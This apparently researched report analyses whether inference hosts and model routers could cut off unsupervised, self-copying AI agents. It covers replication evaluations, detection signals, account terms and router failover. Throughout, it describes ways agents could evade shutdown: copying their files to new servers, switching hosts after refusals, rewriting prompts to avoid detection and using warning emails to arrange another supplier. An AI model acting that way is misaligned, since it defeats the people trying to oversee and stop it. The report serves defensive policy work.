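# Third-Party Hosts and Routers for Open-Weight AI Models, and Whether They Can Shut Agents Off

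## How agents come to depend on hosted open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set during training. Running the model on new text to get output is called inference. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu have published weights. Claude and GPT are closed models, which customers can access only through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over the internet.

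Open weights cost almost nothing to download but are expensive to run. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte of memory. A common data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes thirteen chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to four, which is still more than most people own, and a machine that serves a single customer sits idle most of the day. So most people and programs that use an open-weight model buy its output from a host, a company that runs the model on its own or rented hardware and sells the results through an API. Many of them buy through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several hosts. The price is attractive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model was three index points behind the leading closed model and cost 60% as much.

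Some of the customers are agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and act on its output with tools such as a browser or a command line. If many agents were running with nobody in charge, somebody would have to stop them, and sellers of inference are among the few businesses these agents can't do without. Hosts and routers might work as a shutdown point, meaning a party or small group that could stop an agent by refusing it service, but there may be too many hosts and routers for that.

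### One request, there and back

An agent that answers customer email for a small shop might be a program that runs on a rented server and contains no model. When an email arrives, the program combines standing instructions, notes from earlier work, a list of available tools, and the email itself into one long text. It sends this text through an API, along with the name of a model and a key that identifies the paying account.

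The request goes first to a router, which picks a host that sells that model and forwards the text to it. The host's software splits the text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and uses the model's weights to generate an answer one token at a time. The answer returns through the router, and the account is charged for the tokens. If the answer is an instruction to look up an order number, for example, the agent's program does the lookup, adds the result to the text, and sends all of it to the router again. One email might take five of these rounds, and a programming job might take several hundred.

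The model stores nothing about the agent between rounds. Its weights are the same for every customer and don't change with use, so the agent's program can send the next round to a different host, even one in another country, and carry on as before. If a host fails or refuses a request, a router may automatically resend it to another host, which is called failover.

An agent that is refused inference can't take its next step, but its files and program remain on the server. If any supplier accepts its requests a week later, it picks up from its notes. Only someone with access to the server can remove it permanently.

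### Who can say no

How much a refusal achieves depends on where the model runs and who owns the right to run it.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse inference | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | The developer | That model, everywhere at once |
| Open-weight model from a host | Each host, and each router, for its own customers | One supplier of a model that others also sell |
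| Open-weight model on the operator's own machine | Nobody outside | Nothing, until someone reaches the machine |

Closed models are the simplest case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, describes them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* as models with private parameters, accessible only through interfaces the developer controls. Some developers also sell access through cloud companies, but they still set the terms. An agent that loses its account can try another company's closed model, but only a handful of companies offer one at the frontier.

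The developer of an open-weight model has little control over who uses it. Moonshot AI can close an account on its own service, but it can't shut off a copy of its Kimi model that another company has downloaded. Each host decides for itself whom to serve, and a refusal by one host delays an agent by a few seconds if others keep selling. Matching the effect of a closed developer's single decision would take a coordinated cutoff, in which many hosts and routers refuse service to the same agents at about the same time.

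An operator who runs a model on their own machine buys nothing from a host, so no host can refuse to serve them. Someone who knows where the machine is can still cut its power or network connection. Hardware keeps people from running models this way. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, but the strongest open-weight models are many times that size.

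Normally, the person who started an agent can stop it by closing the program. Shutdown becomes a problem with an agent population, meaning many running agents that share an origin or configuration and that no responsible person controls. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes how such a population could arise when an agent becomes able to copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The copies would outlive the first agent's task, and no single party would have the authority to shut them down on all the systems they run on.

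### Copying an agent without copying a model

In *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026), a writer who goes by eggsyntax pointed out that an agent can copy itself without copying its model's weights. Much of the worry about self-copying AI has concerned weights. To copy those, a model would have to get about a terabyte of data out of a company that guards it, then find hardware able to run it.

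The essay's example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became very popular early in the year. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of such agents, describes OpenClaw as connecting a language model to persistent memory, tools, scheduling and messaging channels. These components are all generic, and anyone can download them. A handful of text files make one OpenClaw agent different from another. The main one is SOUL.md. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, it holds the agent's personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session.

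eggsyntax puts these files at about 50 KB. Even with a history and a to-do list on top, an agent comes to perhaps a megabyte, against the terabyte of a large model. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second the megabyte takes about a second to upload. The terabyte would take nine days. To reproduce, then, an agent has to copy its text files to another server, install the public framework there and start it. If its owner has left it with access to a cloud account, it may need nothing else. The new copy calls the same model through the same kind of API as the old one, and both can switch to a different model later.

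Some readers of *Personality Self-Replicators* disliked the name. One commenter preferred "scaffolded system" for the combination of model, prompts, memory and tools. The author replied that this would obscure the point that only the few files carrying the identity have to be copied, not the model or most of the scaffolding.

Such an agent is smaller but more dependent on others. It needs a server and a supply of inference, which companies sell and can stop selling, and money for both. Free plans may cover the server at first, but large amounts of inference are harder to get for free, and eggsyntax expected agents to need income sooner or later. People were already experimenting with agents that fund themselves and buy their own inference, mostly without success. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that might one day pay their own way, also notes that today's agents keep running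 only as long as a human operator provides computing power and tools.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The broader scenario, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, predates OpenClaw. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, treated such agents as a distinct class of threat in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) recount this analysis in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their own tests showed that open-weight models could copy their weights from one machine to another without human help.

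RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues at AISI released in April 2025, covers agents that replicate without copying model weights, by calling someone else's model. It labels this case "API only". eggsyntax learned of this after publishing *Personality Self-Replicators* and added a note crediting RepliBench with the idea. A former AISI researcher wrote in the comments that the institute had done a good deal of internal analysis of this case, but that the RepliBench paper had little discussion of it.

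RepliBench breaks replication into four skills: getting weights, getting computing power and money, setting up on new hardware, and staying there. In the first results, which Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families of tasks, with ten tries at each. The latest published scores are in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and cover 11 of the 20 evaluations. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025.

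The results behind that average varied by step. The top models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to set themselves up on new machines and keep their access. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent must complete every step in sequence and undetected, and it had no evidence of a model attempting to replicate spontaneously. An agent like OpenClaw needs no weights, so it can skip one of the harder steps. The scores are for models from the summer of 2025, well over a year older than those on sale in December 2026.

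### Four routes to shutdown

Someone has to notice an unsupervised agent before anyone can stop it, and by default it looks like any other small web application that calls a language model. Assuming people have noticed the agent and want it gone, eggsyntax lists four ways to stop it.

The most direct way to shut off an agent is to have the company that rents out its server switch the server off. This works well against an agent that is visible on the open web and uses an ordinary provider. It works less well if the agent hides its location, and eggsyntax expected real difficulty if agents could run on a distributed system with no single operator. The essay was a response to a project called Moltbunker, which advertised such a system for agents. eggsyntax thought Moltbunker was probably a scam, but found it plausible that a working equivalent would appear within a year.

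Sellers of inference could also look for requests from such agents and block them. This is a partial remedy, according to eggsyntax, because an agent can switch to any other model and provider, and can make its requests harder to recognise. At the time of the essay, only the most sophisticated models could support a long-running agent, but eggsyntax expected other models, including open ones, to become able to do so.

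Cutting off an agent's money is fairly easy if it pays by credit card. eggsyntax thought agents were more likely to pay with crypto tokens, but admitted not knowing how hard it is to shut a token down. New tokens are so easy to issue that agents might switch between them faster than anyone could shut them down.

The remaining option is to attack the agents' own software. Security researchers found many vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, and most software that agents write for themselves is probably no more secure. But the frameworks' developers are patching quickly, and eggsyntax declined to predict whether they or the attackers would stay ahead.

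The overall difficulty rating ranges from simple in the easiest cases to very difficult for an agent that combines an open model with something like Moltbunker. eggsyntax used computer viruses as a comparison. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind the Emotet malware and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. One commenter warned that partial suppression may leave the toughest agents behind.

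Most of these routes work the same way whichever model the agent uses. Server companies and banks don't care whether a customer's program calls Claude or Kimi. Refusing inference is the exception, because whether it works depends on how many companies sell a model good enough for the job.

### Are open-weight models good enough?

One reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* thought the essay too relaxed on this point, arguing that an agent that can switch providers or fall back on its own open model is beyond the reach of anyone selling inference. In reply, eggsyntax wrote that open models were, as far as they knew, still too far behind to do long tasks well. The first agents of this kind would therefore have to buy inference from the few API providers with capable enough models, and those providers would be a very powerful point of intervention. Largely for that reason, eggsyntax did not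 expect the first wave to do much damage, and put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams that humans start.

That was in March 2026, and by December there were figures to check it against. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each leading open-weight model's score on a composite index and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On December 3, the overall open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

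The argument in the reply was about a level of ability, which a lag doesn't measure, so a lag of three to six months doesn't in itself support eggsyntax. The best closed models of March 2026 could already run long-lived agents, which is an assumption behind the whole essay. Counting back 93 and 177 days from December 3 gives September 1 and June 9, both after the essay. So on this index, the two open-weight leaders outscore every closed model that the public could use when eggsyntax wrote.

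An index of general ability may overstate how well open models would perform as unsupervised agents, which need to complete long tasks. METR measures this more directly by estimating the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In its 2025 figures, AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four months on a general index and by up to eight on METR's tasks. It suggested that open models' developers might be tuning for popular benchmarks, or that their models really do struggle more with long tasks. Mozilla repeated the comparison on METR's data in 2026 and found a gap of about 4.4 months. By its estimate, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, so when the best closed model manages twelve hours, the best open one manages about seven. Claude Opus 4.6 stood at roughly twelve hours in February 2026. With a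 4.4-month lag, open-weight models would have reached that level around midsummer.

Other measurements scatter more widely:

- The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index.
- For hacking skills, which bear on how much harm an agent could do, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months back. AISI got four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
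- The least flattering estimate is in *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. The gap was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see and so can't train for.

The private-test figure deserves the most weight of these, for that last reason. But even if the open-weight leaders still lagged by the full eight to ten months in December 2026, they would match the closed models of February to April, which are the ones eggsyntax had in mind. On the estimates that give a shorter lag, they passed that level months ago.

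The reply still partly holds if the capability an agent needs to earn a living keeps rising. An agent that has to support itself competes with other agents, many of them running on better models, and the people it might defraud get better filters every month. An agent that can sustain seven hours of work might earn enough in March but not by December. None of these benchmarks measures this rising requirement. It may keep the strongest closed models worth paying for, which would leave their developers with some of the control that eggsyntax described.

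An agent that has just lost access to its closed-model account needs a model good enough to keep it running, not necessarily the best one available. The open-weight models most likely to be good enough are too large for nearly anyone to run at home, so the agent will probably send its next request to a host.

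## What an inference host sees and what it can refuse

The agent needs an API key to send that request, and the key belongs to an account that somebody opened. The host has several chances to refuse the customer, starting at sign-up.

### Opening an account

At most hosts, signing up takes a few minutes. According to its *Privacy Policy*, DeepInfra collects a name and an email address and automatically records the network address and time of each request. Together AI takes an email address, a user name and billing information. Neither company's terms require an identity document.

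SiliconFlow, a Chinese host, asks for much more. Individuals can't add money to an account until they give the details of a Chinese identity card, or one of a few residence and travel permits, and scan their face with the Alipay app. A company can have its legal representative do the scan, or show that it controls a corporate bank account by reporting the amount of a random transfer. SiliconFlow cites China's Cybersecurity Law as the reason for these checks, which makes them a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, a legal duty to establish who a customer is.

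When a host doesn't check documents, the payment is probably the best evidence of who the customer is, because a bank has usually identified the cardholder. The host doesn't see the bank's file, and some hosts don't process payments themselves. DeepInfra, for example, uses the payment company Stripe. But the host knows that the card works, and police could trace the payment to a person, though that person is the victim if the card was stolen.

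A host can also refuse or delay a customer at this stage. Together AI withholds credit bought by bank transfer until the money clears. According to Fireworks AI's *Why might my account be suspended even with remaining credits*, the company may pause an account if payment verification fails, and a manual review can also lead to restrictions.

These checks all concern the person who opened the account. Suppose a developer signs up with their own card, starts an agent and loses interest. The agent then copies itself, along with the key, to three other servers. The host's records are still accurate, including the face scan if the host is SiliconFlow, but the person they describe is no longer running the agent. The records still give the host someone to contact, and that person can cancel the key or the card.

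### Keys, limits and bills

Anyone who holds an API key can spend the account's money. DeepInfra's *Terms of Service* forbid customers from sharing keys and make them liable for everything done with their keys, whether or not they authorised it.

Hosts limit how fast an account can send requests. Fireworks AI limits tokens and, according to its *Account quotas*, rejects anything above 6,000 requests a minute across the whole account. Modular's *Rate limits* says that Modular also counts all of an organisation's requests together. A thousand agents, each calling its model six times a minute, could run on one Fireworks account and look to the host like a single busy customer, unless they hit the token limit first.

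Groq's *Acceptable Use & Responsible AI Policy* (2025) forbids customers from opening several accounts, or spreading usage over several organisations, to get around its limits. The rule presumably exists to protect Groq's capacity, but it would also help against an agent population, because Groq could close a cluster of linked accounts without having to prove what the agents were doing.

Billing can stop an agent without anyone deciding to stop it. Most Fireworks AI customers pay in advance, and they can set a monthly spending limit. The company emails a warning at 80% of the limit and pauses all requests at 100%, though large enterprise customers get only the warnings. In older documentation, Fireworks AI said spending limits were meant to prevent fraud. New customers with a valid payment method could spend $50 a month, or $500 once they had spent $100 in total.

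An abandoned agent on a prepaid account will run out of money unless its owner switched on automatic top-ups, in which case it can continue until the card expires or the owner notices the charges. Billing is also a slow way to detect a problem. Fireworks AI's *How does billing and credit usage work* warns that the spending total can lag behind live traffic by a day or more, and an agent that copies itself could make many copies in a day.

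### What the host keeps

In an ordinary setup, the host's machines must hold the text of a request in readable form while they generate the answer. An agent resends its instructions, notes and recent results in every round, so the host can learn more about the agent's work from one request in the middle of a job than from a year of invoices.

Most hosts of open-weight models delete prompts and outputs almost at once after serving a request. A host's promise not to store them is called zero data retention. Fireworks AI does this by default for open models, according to its *Zero Data Retention*, and keeps the text in temporary memory for the length of the request, or for several minutes if it is reusing part of the text. Together AI lets any customer switch zero data retention on. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that also sells inference, stores no inputs or outputs unless the customer turns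 on a feature for analysing them. Hugging Face passes requests to other hosts and promises in its *Security & Compliance* not to store the requests or responses it passes along. It keeps debugging logs for up to 30 days, without user data, and each host's own policy covers the data that host receives.

The promises have exceptions. DeepInfra may keep records to investigate fraud, security incidents or abuse, and it reserves the right in *Data privacy* to log a small portion of requests for debugging or security. Fireworks' Response API stores whole conversations for 30 days unless the customer opts out. If content in a batch job (many requests submitted at once) violates DigitalOcean's policies, the company keeps it for up to a year as evidence for law enforcement.

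Only metadata remains after deletion. Fireworks logs token counts, and DeepInfra logs each request's identifier, cost and sampling parameters, the settings that control how random the output is. Together AI may use such data to watch for abuse, but it promises not to use the data in a way that identifies the customer, which limits the data's usefulness for finding an abuser. A separate clause lets the company monitor customers' use for breaches of its terms.

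A host with a zero data retention policy can still screen requests, because software can check the text in memory before the host deletes it. OpenAI, for example, offers some customers a form of zero retention that includes automated safety monitoring.

A host without logs cannot search past requests. Suppose the police bring a host the opening lines of the instructions that an agent population uses. A host with 30 days of logs can list every account that sent those lines in that time, while a host with no logs can only start watching for them. This matters little if the agents are active, since they will send the same lines again within minutes. It matters more if some of them have gone quiet, or if the police want to know what the agents did last week.

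### Requests without agents

A host sorts its traffic by request and by account. The request format does not identify which agent sent a request, or whether an agent sent it at all. A company selling a customer-service product may use one key to send requests from ten thousand agents. One agent may also hold keys at five hosts, each of which sees only part of its work. When a request comes through a router, the host may see only the router's account.

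The host also can't tell from an agent's requests whether anyone is in charge of it. An agent whose owner has abandoned it can send the same requests as one whose owner is asleep.

The best remaining indirect signal is probably the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each request, because copies of an agent tend to start with the same ones. Hosts already detect repeated openings for prompt caching, in which the host saves its intermediate calculations for a piece of text and reuses them when another request begins the same way, which is faster and cheaper. DeepInfra promises to use these saved calculations only for serving requests, so it would have to change its terms before using them to trace agents. It could still compare the text of incoming requests separately.

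Ordinary agents also send repeated text. All OpenClaw agents send some of the same framework text, so a host that blocked that text would cut them all off. The contents of an agent's SOUL.md file are more distinctive, but people share templates for these files, and an agent can edit its own.

Tool definitions describe the tools a model can use and how to use them. An agent that can rent servers, move money and copy files has the tools it needs to spread, but a company's engineers may manage their cloud account with a program that has the same tools. If a host refused every request with this combination of tools, most of the requests it refused would come from engineers' programs.

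A host learns less from timing and volume, but it can measure them without reading any text. Steady requests through the night suggest an unattended program, but that program could be running an overnight report or a scheduled backup check. A sudden rise in traffic might mean that an agent is copying itself or that a small company's product has become popular. The same key being used from servers in several countries could indicate a spreading agent or a business that wants fast service for customers abroad.

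False positives are a bigger problem when unwanted agents are rare. Suppose a host has 100,000 accounts, and unwanted agents use 50 of them. A test that catches 90% of the unwanted agents and wrongly flags only 1% of the other accounts would produce 45 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Someone at the host would have to review about 23 flagged accounts to find one used by an unwanted agent, and with zero data retention there might be little to review.

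A host is much better placed to stop an agent that somebody else has already found than to discover one itself. If a victim or a server company supplies a copy of the agent's files, the host can search incoming requests for a long passage from them that is unlikely to appear anywhere else. This should produce few false positives, but the search will miss the agent if it rewrites the passage.

### What hosts' terms allow

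Once a host has identified an account, its contract with the customer determines whether it may close it. The table compares five hosts.

| Host | Identity and payment data | Grounds for suspension include |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Email address, user name, billing information | Breach of terms; credible risk of harm or liability to the company or others; legal requirement; late payment |
| Fireworks AI | Payment method | Spending limit reached; failed payment check; manual review |
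| DeepInfra | Name, email address, payment through Stripe | Breach of use rules; security or legal risk to the company, its services or other customers; legal requirement; late payment |
| Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) | Full name, email address, user name; payment information for paid services | Any reason or none |
| SiliconFlow | Identity document and face scan, or company verification, before adding money | A third party reports that it did not consent to a payment |

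The rules on permitted use concern what customers do with a model. Together AI prohibits unlawful material and anything that encourages a crime. DeepInfra bans illegal, fraudulent or deceptive uses, including impersonation. Groq's longer list includes offensive hacking, phishing and unsolicited mass email. Its rules come closest to addressing unsupervised agents, because they bar customers from automating, without human supervision, decisions that seriously affect people's rights in fields such as employment and healthcare. Groq can also require customers to explain what they are using the service for, which an agent running an account on its own might find hard to do convincingly.

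None of these three hosts prohibits running an agent that has no responsible person. An abandoned agent that covered its running costs by writing product descriptions might break no rule. To remove it, a host would need a more general power, and the hosts' powers differ. Together AI can act on a credible risk of harm to a third party. DeepInfra's power to suspend over risk covers only risks to itself, its services and its other customers, so it can act on danger to an outsider only if that danger also creates a legal or security problem for one of them, or if the agent is breaking a use rule. Hugging Face can close an account "with or without cause". ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, describes a similar power at Fireworks AI and has found clauses of this type on 267 platforms.

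The contracts also affect how quickly a host can act. Together AI agrees to take reasonable steps to warn a customer in writing before suspension. DeepInfra gives notice where practicable and must restore service promptly once the cause is gone. These are sensible protections for a business that depends on its supplier, but if an agent reads the account's email, a warning gives it time to arrange another supplier.

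A host's terms describe its powers but give little idea of how often it uses them. Even large developers have said little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) looked at ten leading developers, all of which published acceptable use rules. Only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

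### Reasons to look, and reasons not to

DigitalOcean sells open-weight models and Anthropic's Claude models on the same platform. By default, it stores no text when a customer uses an open-weight model it runs, but all prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 must be kept for 30 days for safety reviews.

Other developers also keep more control over retention than hosts do. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts, for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval for zero retention. Google Cloud may log prompts and analyse patterns of use for Google's frontier models. Anthropic requires commercial customers to cooperate with requests for information, including identity checks. Mistral AI both develops and hosts models. Its *Zero data retention* requires customers to give a legitimate reason for wanting zero retention, which the company may reject.

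Model capability explains part of this difference. For its other models on DigitalOcean, Anthropic deletes prompts after generating the answer, with exceptions for legal requirements and malicious use, so it reserves mandatory retention for the Fable models. But a developer also has commercial reasons, which a host lacks, to care about misuse. If a Claude agent defrauds pensioners, news coverage will name Claude, whereas coverage of the same fraud by a Kimi agent may name Moonshot AI but is unlikely to name the host. DeepInfra's terms treat open-source models as third-party content for which it accepts no responsibility.

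Hosts of the same open-weight model sell nearly the same product. They can compete on speed and reliability, but a customer annoyed by one host's questions can get the same weights elsewhere by changing a few lines of configuration. Price competition also leaves little money for checking customers. If a customer spends $50 a month and the host keeps 20% as profit, ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour would use up that month's $10 profit. A host can afford to review its large accounts individually, but it has to rely on software for small ones.

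Fraud, however, gives even a host with no interest in AI safety a reason to verify cards, restrict new accounts and watch for sudden spending. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank can take the money back from the host after the computing time has been used. A host with too many disputes may also face higher fees from its payment processor or lose the ability to take cards. To reduce fraud and credit risk, DeepInfra may exchange customers' personal data with other companies. SiliconFlow's top-up rules let it immediately block an account, including its API requests, if someone reports that they never agreed to pay for it.

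Legal liability is a weaker incentive because hosts try to pass it on to their customers. DeepInfra's customers must cover its losses from third-party claims over their use of the service, unless DeepInfra's own gross negligence is the sole cause. That promise is worth very little if the customer is an agent with a prepaid balance of $40 rather than a solvent company, so a host that fears lawsuits has a reason to find out whether a real person is responsible for an account.

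Fraud controls target customers who don't pay, so they should catch some agents that pay with stolen cards. But an agent that pays on time, stays under its rate limit and draws no complaints will pass these controls, and the host has a commercial reason to keep it as a customer.

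## How model routers choose hosts, and whether they help or hinder a cutoff

If a customer comes through a router, the host may not know which customer it is. A router sits between many customers and many hosts, so it could cut an agent off from all of those hosts with one decision. But customers use routers largely for reliability, and a router's software looks for another host whenever one fails.

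### From request to host

OpenRouter, a commercial router that offers more than 400 models from over 60 hosts, explains its method in *How OpenRouter Model Routing Works*. Other routers differ in the details, but the main steps are similar. Suppose the shop's email agent asks for an open-weight model:

1. The router looks up the API key, finds the account it belongs to and checks that the account has credit.
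2. It lists the hosts that sell the model.
3. It removes hosts that don't fit the customer's settings. A customer can name hosts to use or avoid, set a maximum price, or insist on zero data retention. If the request includes tools, OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* adds that hosts without tool support drop out too.
4. It ranks the remaining hosts by price, speed and recent reliability.
5. It attaches its own key for the first host on the list, in place of the customer's key.
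6. It forwards the request, returns the answer and charges the account.
7. If the host returns an error instead, the router may try the next host.

To rank hosts, OpenRouter first moves any host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the end of the list. It then picks at random among the cheapest of the others, weighting each host by one divided by the square of its price. If one healthy host charges $1 per million tokens and another charges $3, their weights are 1 and 1/9, so the cheaper host gets nine requests out of ten. A third host that charges $2 but has just had outages comes last. Customers can replace this default with their own order, or ask for the fastest or cheapest host.

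OpenRouter chooses hosts differently when a request includes tools, as most agents' requests do. It sorts hosts into tiers by how well they handle tool calls and uses price only to choose within a tier. The hosts that handle tools worst therefore get little of an agent's traffic unless the better ones fail.

OpenRouter's response to an error depends on the type of error. If a host is down or has hit a rate limit, OpenRouter automatically tries another host of the same model. If a moderation filter refuses the request, OpenRouter tries a different model, provided the customer has listed one. If a host reports that the request is malformed, OpenRouter returns the error directly to the customer. A host's decision to stop serving a particular customer is not among the listed triggers for switching hosts or models, so it might end the request. But if a host only slowed the agent down with rate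 limits, OpenRouter would send the agent's requests to another host, and the agent's own program can always try again and name a different host.

A router could treat refusals differently from other failures. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) define routing rules that list the permitted first hosts, the maximum number of attempts, and which moves between hosts are allowed after which kinds of failure. In their example, the router may go from host A to host B after a timeout at A, but a failure classed as final ends the request. They designed the rules, which are enforced in sealed hardware, to stop routers from secretly switching hosts. A router could use the same kind of rule to class a refusal for abuse as final, so that once one host recognised an agent and refused its request, no other host would receive it.

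### Who runs the router

OpenRouter is a company with staff, terms of service and a New York office, so a host or the police can contact it. Many other routers are just software that customers run themselves. LiteLLM is the most popular open-source example, and others include One API and its offshoot New API. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports over 240 million downloads for LiteLLM and 1.25 million for New API. These figures overstate the number of installations, because automated systems often download the same package each time they rebuild a server.

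Whoever runs LiteLLM supplies the accounts at the hosts and can set budgets, failover and routing rules separately for each team or key. A company might use it to give 500 employees access to models through one internal address, and its administrators could then cut off a stray agent by cancelling one key. If the agent's absent owner is the only person using the software, nobody is there to cancel the key, and the hosts have to refuse the agent's requests themselves.

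Some agent software has built-in router settings. Nous Research's *Provider Routing* describes how users of its agent can set an order of hosts for each model. The settings for a model take effect whenever the agent switches to it, so an owner may have chosen the agent's fallback hosts before leaving.

Informal resellers, often called relays, sell access they have bought or otherwise obtained from someone else. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes their growth to high prices, payment barriers and regional restrictions on the official services. It found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers, so their customers include people with no obvious reason to hide. Reselling often breaks the supplier's rules. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to resell or lease access to their accounts. OpenRouter's standard terms also ban reselling, although its *Terms of Service Enterprise* let large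 customers offer the service to their own customers.

### One account for many customers

When a router attaches its own key, the host sees the router's account, so the shop's email agent, a bank's programming tools and an abandoned agent can all look like one customer. This is called pooled identity, and because of it a host may need the router's help to act against one of them.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined how five self-run routers, including LiteLLM and New API, assign customers to accounts at a model provider. By default, all five choose an account by model, group, provider or route, without considering who the customer is. An operator can reserve an account for one customer, but has to set this up. Three of the five choose again for every request, which spreads each customer's traffic over all the accounts. If such a router has ten accounts at one host and the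 host closes one because of an unwanted agent, the agent's next request goes out through one of the other nine.

Even a router operator that wanted to keep customers apart might not have enough accounts to do so. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI separates API users by organisation and doesn't sell additional organisations through self-service, while Anthropic separates them by workspace and allows up to 100 per organisation. A router with more than 100 customers would have to put some of them together. Hosts of open-weight models might allow more accounts, but they would gain little from managing thousands for one router. If a customer uses their own key for a host, though, the host can see that customer's account and close it, as it could without a router.

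A router can send a host a pseudonym instead of a user's full identity or no identity at all. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, a host that requires a user identity receives a hash, a scrambled code that stays the same for each user but doesn't reveal who the user is. A business that serves many people through one OpenRouter account can add an identifier for each person, which OpenRouter uses when computing the hash. If the business doesn't add these identifiers, all of its users share one identity, and a host that blocks one may block them all.

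The hash lets a host refuse one of OpenRouter's customers without refusing the rest. The host can't get a name from it to pass to the police, and two hosts could use it to check whether they share a customer only if OpenRouter sent both the same hash. The business itself chooses its users' identifiers. OpenRouter's *New features* (2025) introduced them as an optional aid against abuse, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but doesn't require them. OpenRouter now lets organisations register and deactivate their users, but deactivating a user doesn't block that user's requests.

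Several routers may also handle the same request in turn. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that customers typically configure only the first router and can't see the others. The host may know only the last one. If an agent buys from a relay that buys from a second relay that buys from a commercial router, the host's questions about the agent have to go through the router, then the second relay, then the first, and any of them can ignore the request.

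### What a router may do to a customer

OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) give it ample power to cut off an agent. It can suspend a customer, or one of the customer's own users, if a model provider requires or requests it. "Model provider" seems to cover hosts of open-weight models as well as developers. OpenRouter can also revoke a key to protect any third party, a broader power than DeepInfra's, which covers risks to itself and its customers. Finally, it can close any account at any time, with or without a reason or a warning, so it could cut off even an abandoned agent that breaks no rule and harms nobody.

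OpenRouter can also ask customers for information showing that they comply with a model's terms, and suspend those who don't answer. It bans false identities and multiple accounts, but registration may require little more than an email address, so enforcing that ban would depend mainly on payment data and usage patterns.

A router can inspect text before sending it to a host. OpenRouter screens requests for child sexual abuse material, including requests from customers with zero data retention. During the same screening, it could look for a distinctive passage from a known agent's files. One company, instead of more than sixty, would then have to install the search, and the search would cover traffic to hosts that have no interest in looking.

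A router has good reason to honour a popular host's request to cut off an agent. Losing one small customer costs the router almost nothing, while losing its account at that host would make its whole service worse. But closing the account would also lose the host the router's business, so the host might hesitate to threaten it over one agent.

### Ten hosts behind one router

A simple model shows how much the router's decision counts. Suppose an agent buys inference through one router, which can reach *n* hosts. The router drops the agent with probability *r*. If it doesn't, each host refuses the agent with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent tries them all. It loses service if the router drops it or, failing that, if every host refuses:

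P(agent loses service) = *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*ⁿ

If ten hosts each independently refuse an unwanted agent with probability *p* = 0.5, the chance that all ten refuse is 1 in 1,024. If the router also drops half of all unwanted agents, 50.05% are stopped in total, and the hosts account for only about 0.05 percentage points of that. Raising every host's refusal rate to 60% would bring the total to 50.3%, while raising only the router's rate to 60% would bring it to 60.04%.

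Without help from the router, nearly all the hosts have to cut an agent off before it loses service. The table gives the chance that an agent loses service when *r* is zero.

| Chance that each host refuses | 1 host | 3 hosts | 10 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% |

Real hosts also differ, so *p*ⁿ should be the product of ten different probabilities. If one host never refuses anyone, the product is zero, however strict the other nine are. Because of pooled identity, a host that gets no pseudonym from the router can hardly refuse the agent without refusing the router.

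The arithmetic changes completely if the router acts on what hosts tell it. Suppose it closes a customer's account whenever any host asks. The agent then keeps its service only if the router misses it and all ten hosts miss it too:

P(agent loses service) = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5 and a router that finds no agents by itself, this is 99.9%. Any one host that recognises the agent can now end its service through the router, though the hosts are no better at recognising agents than before.

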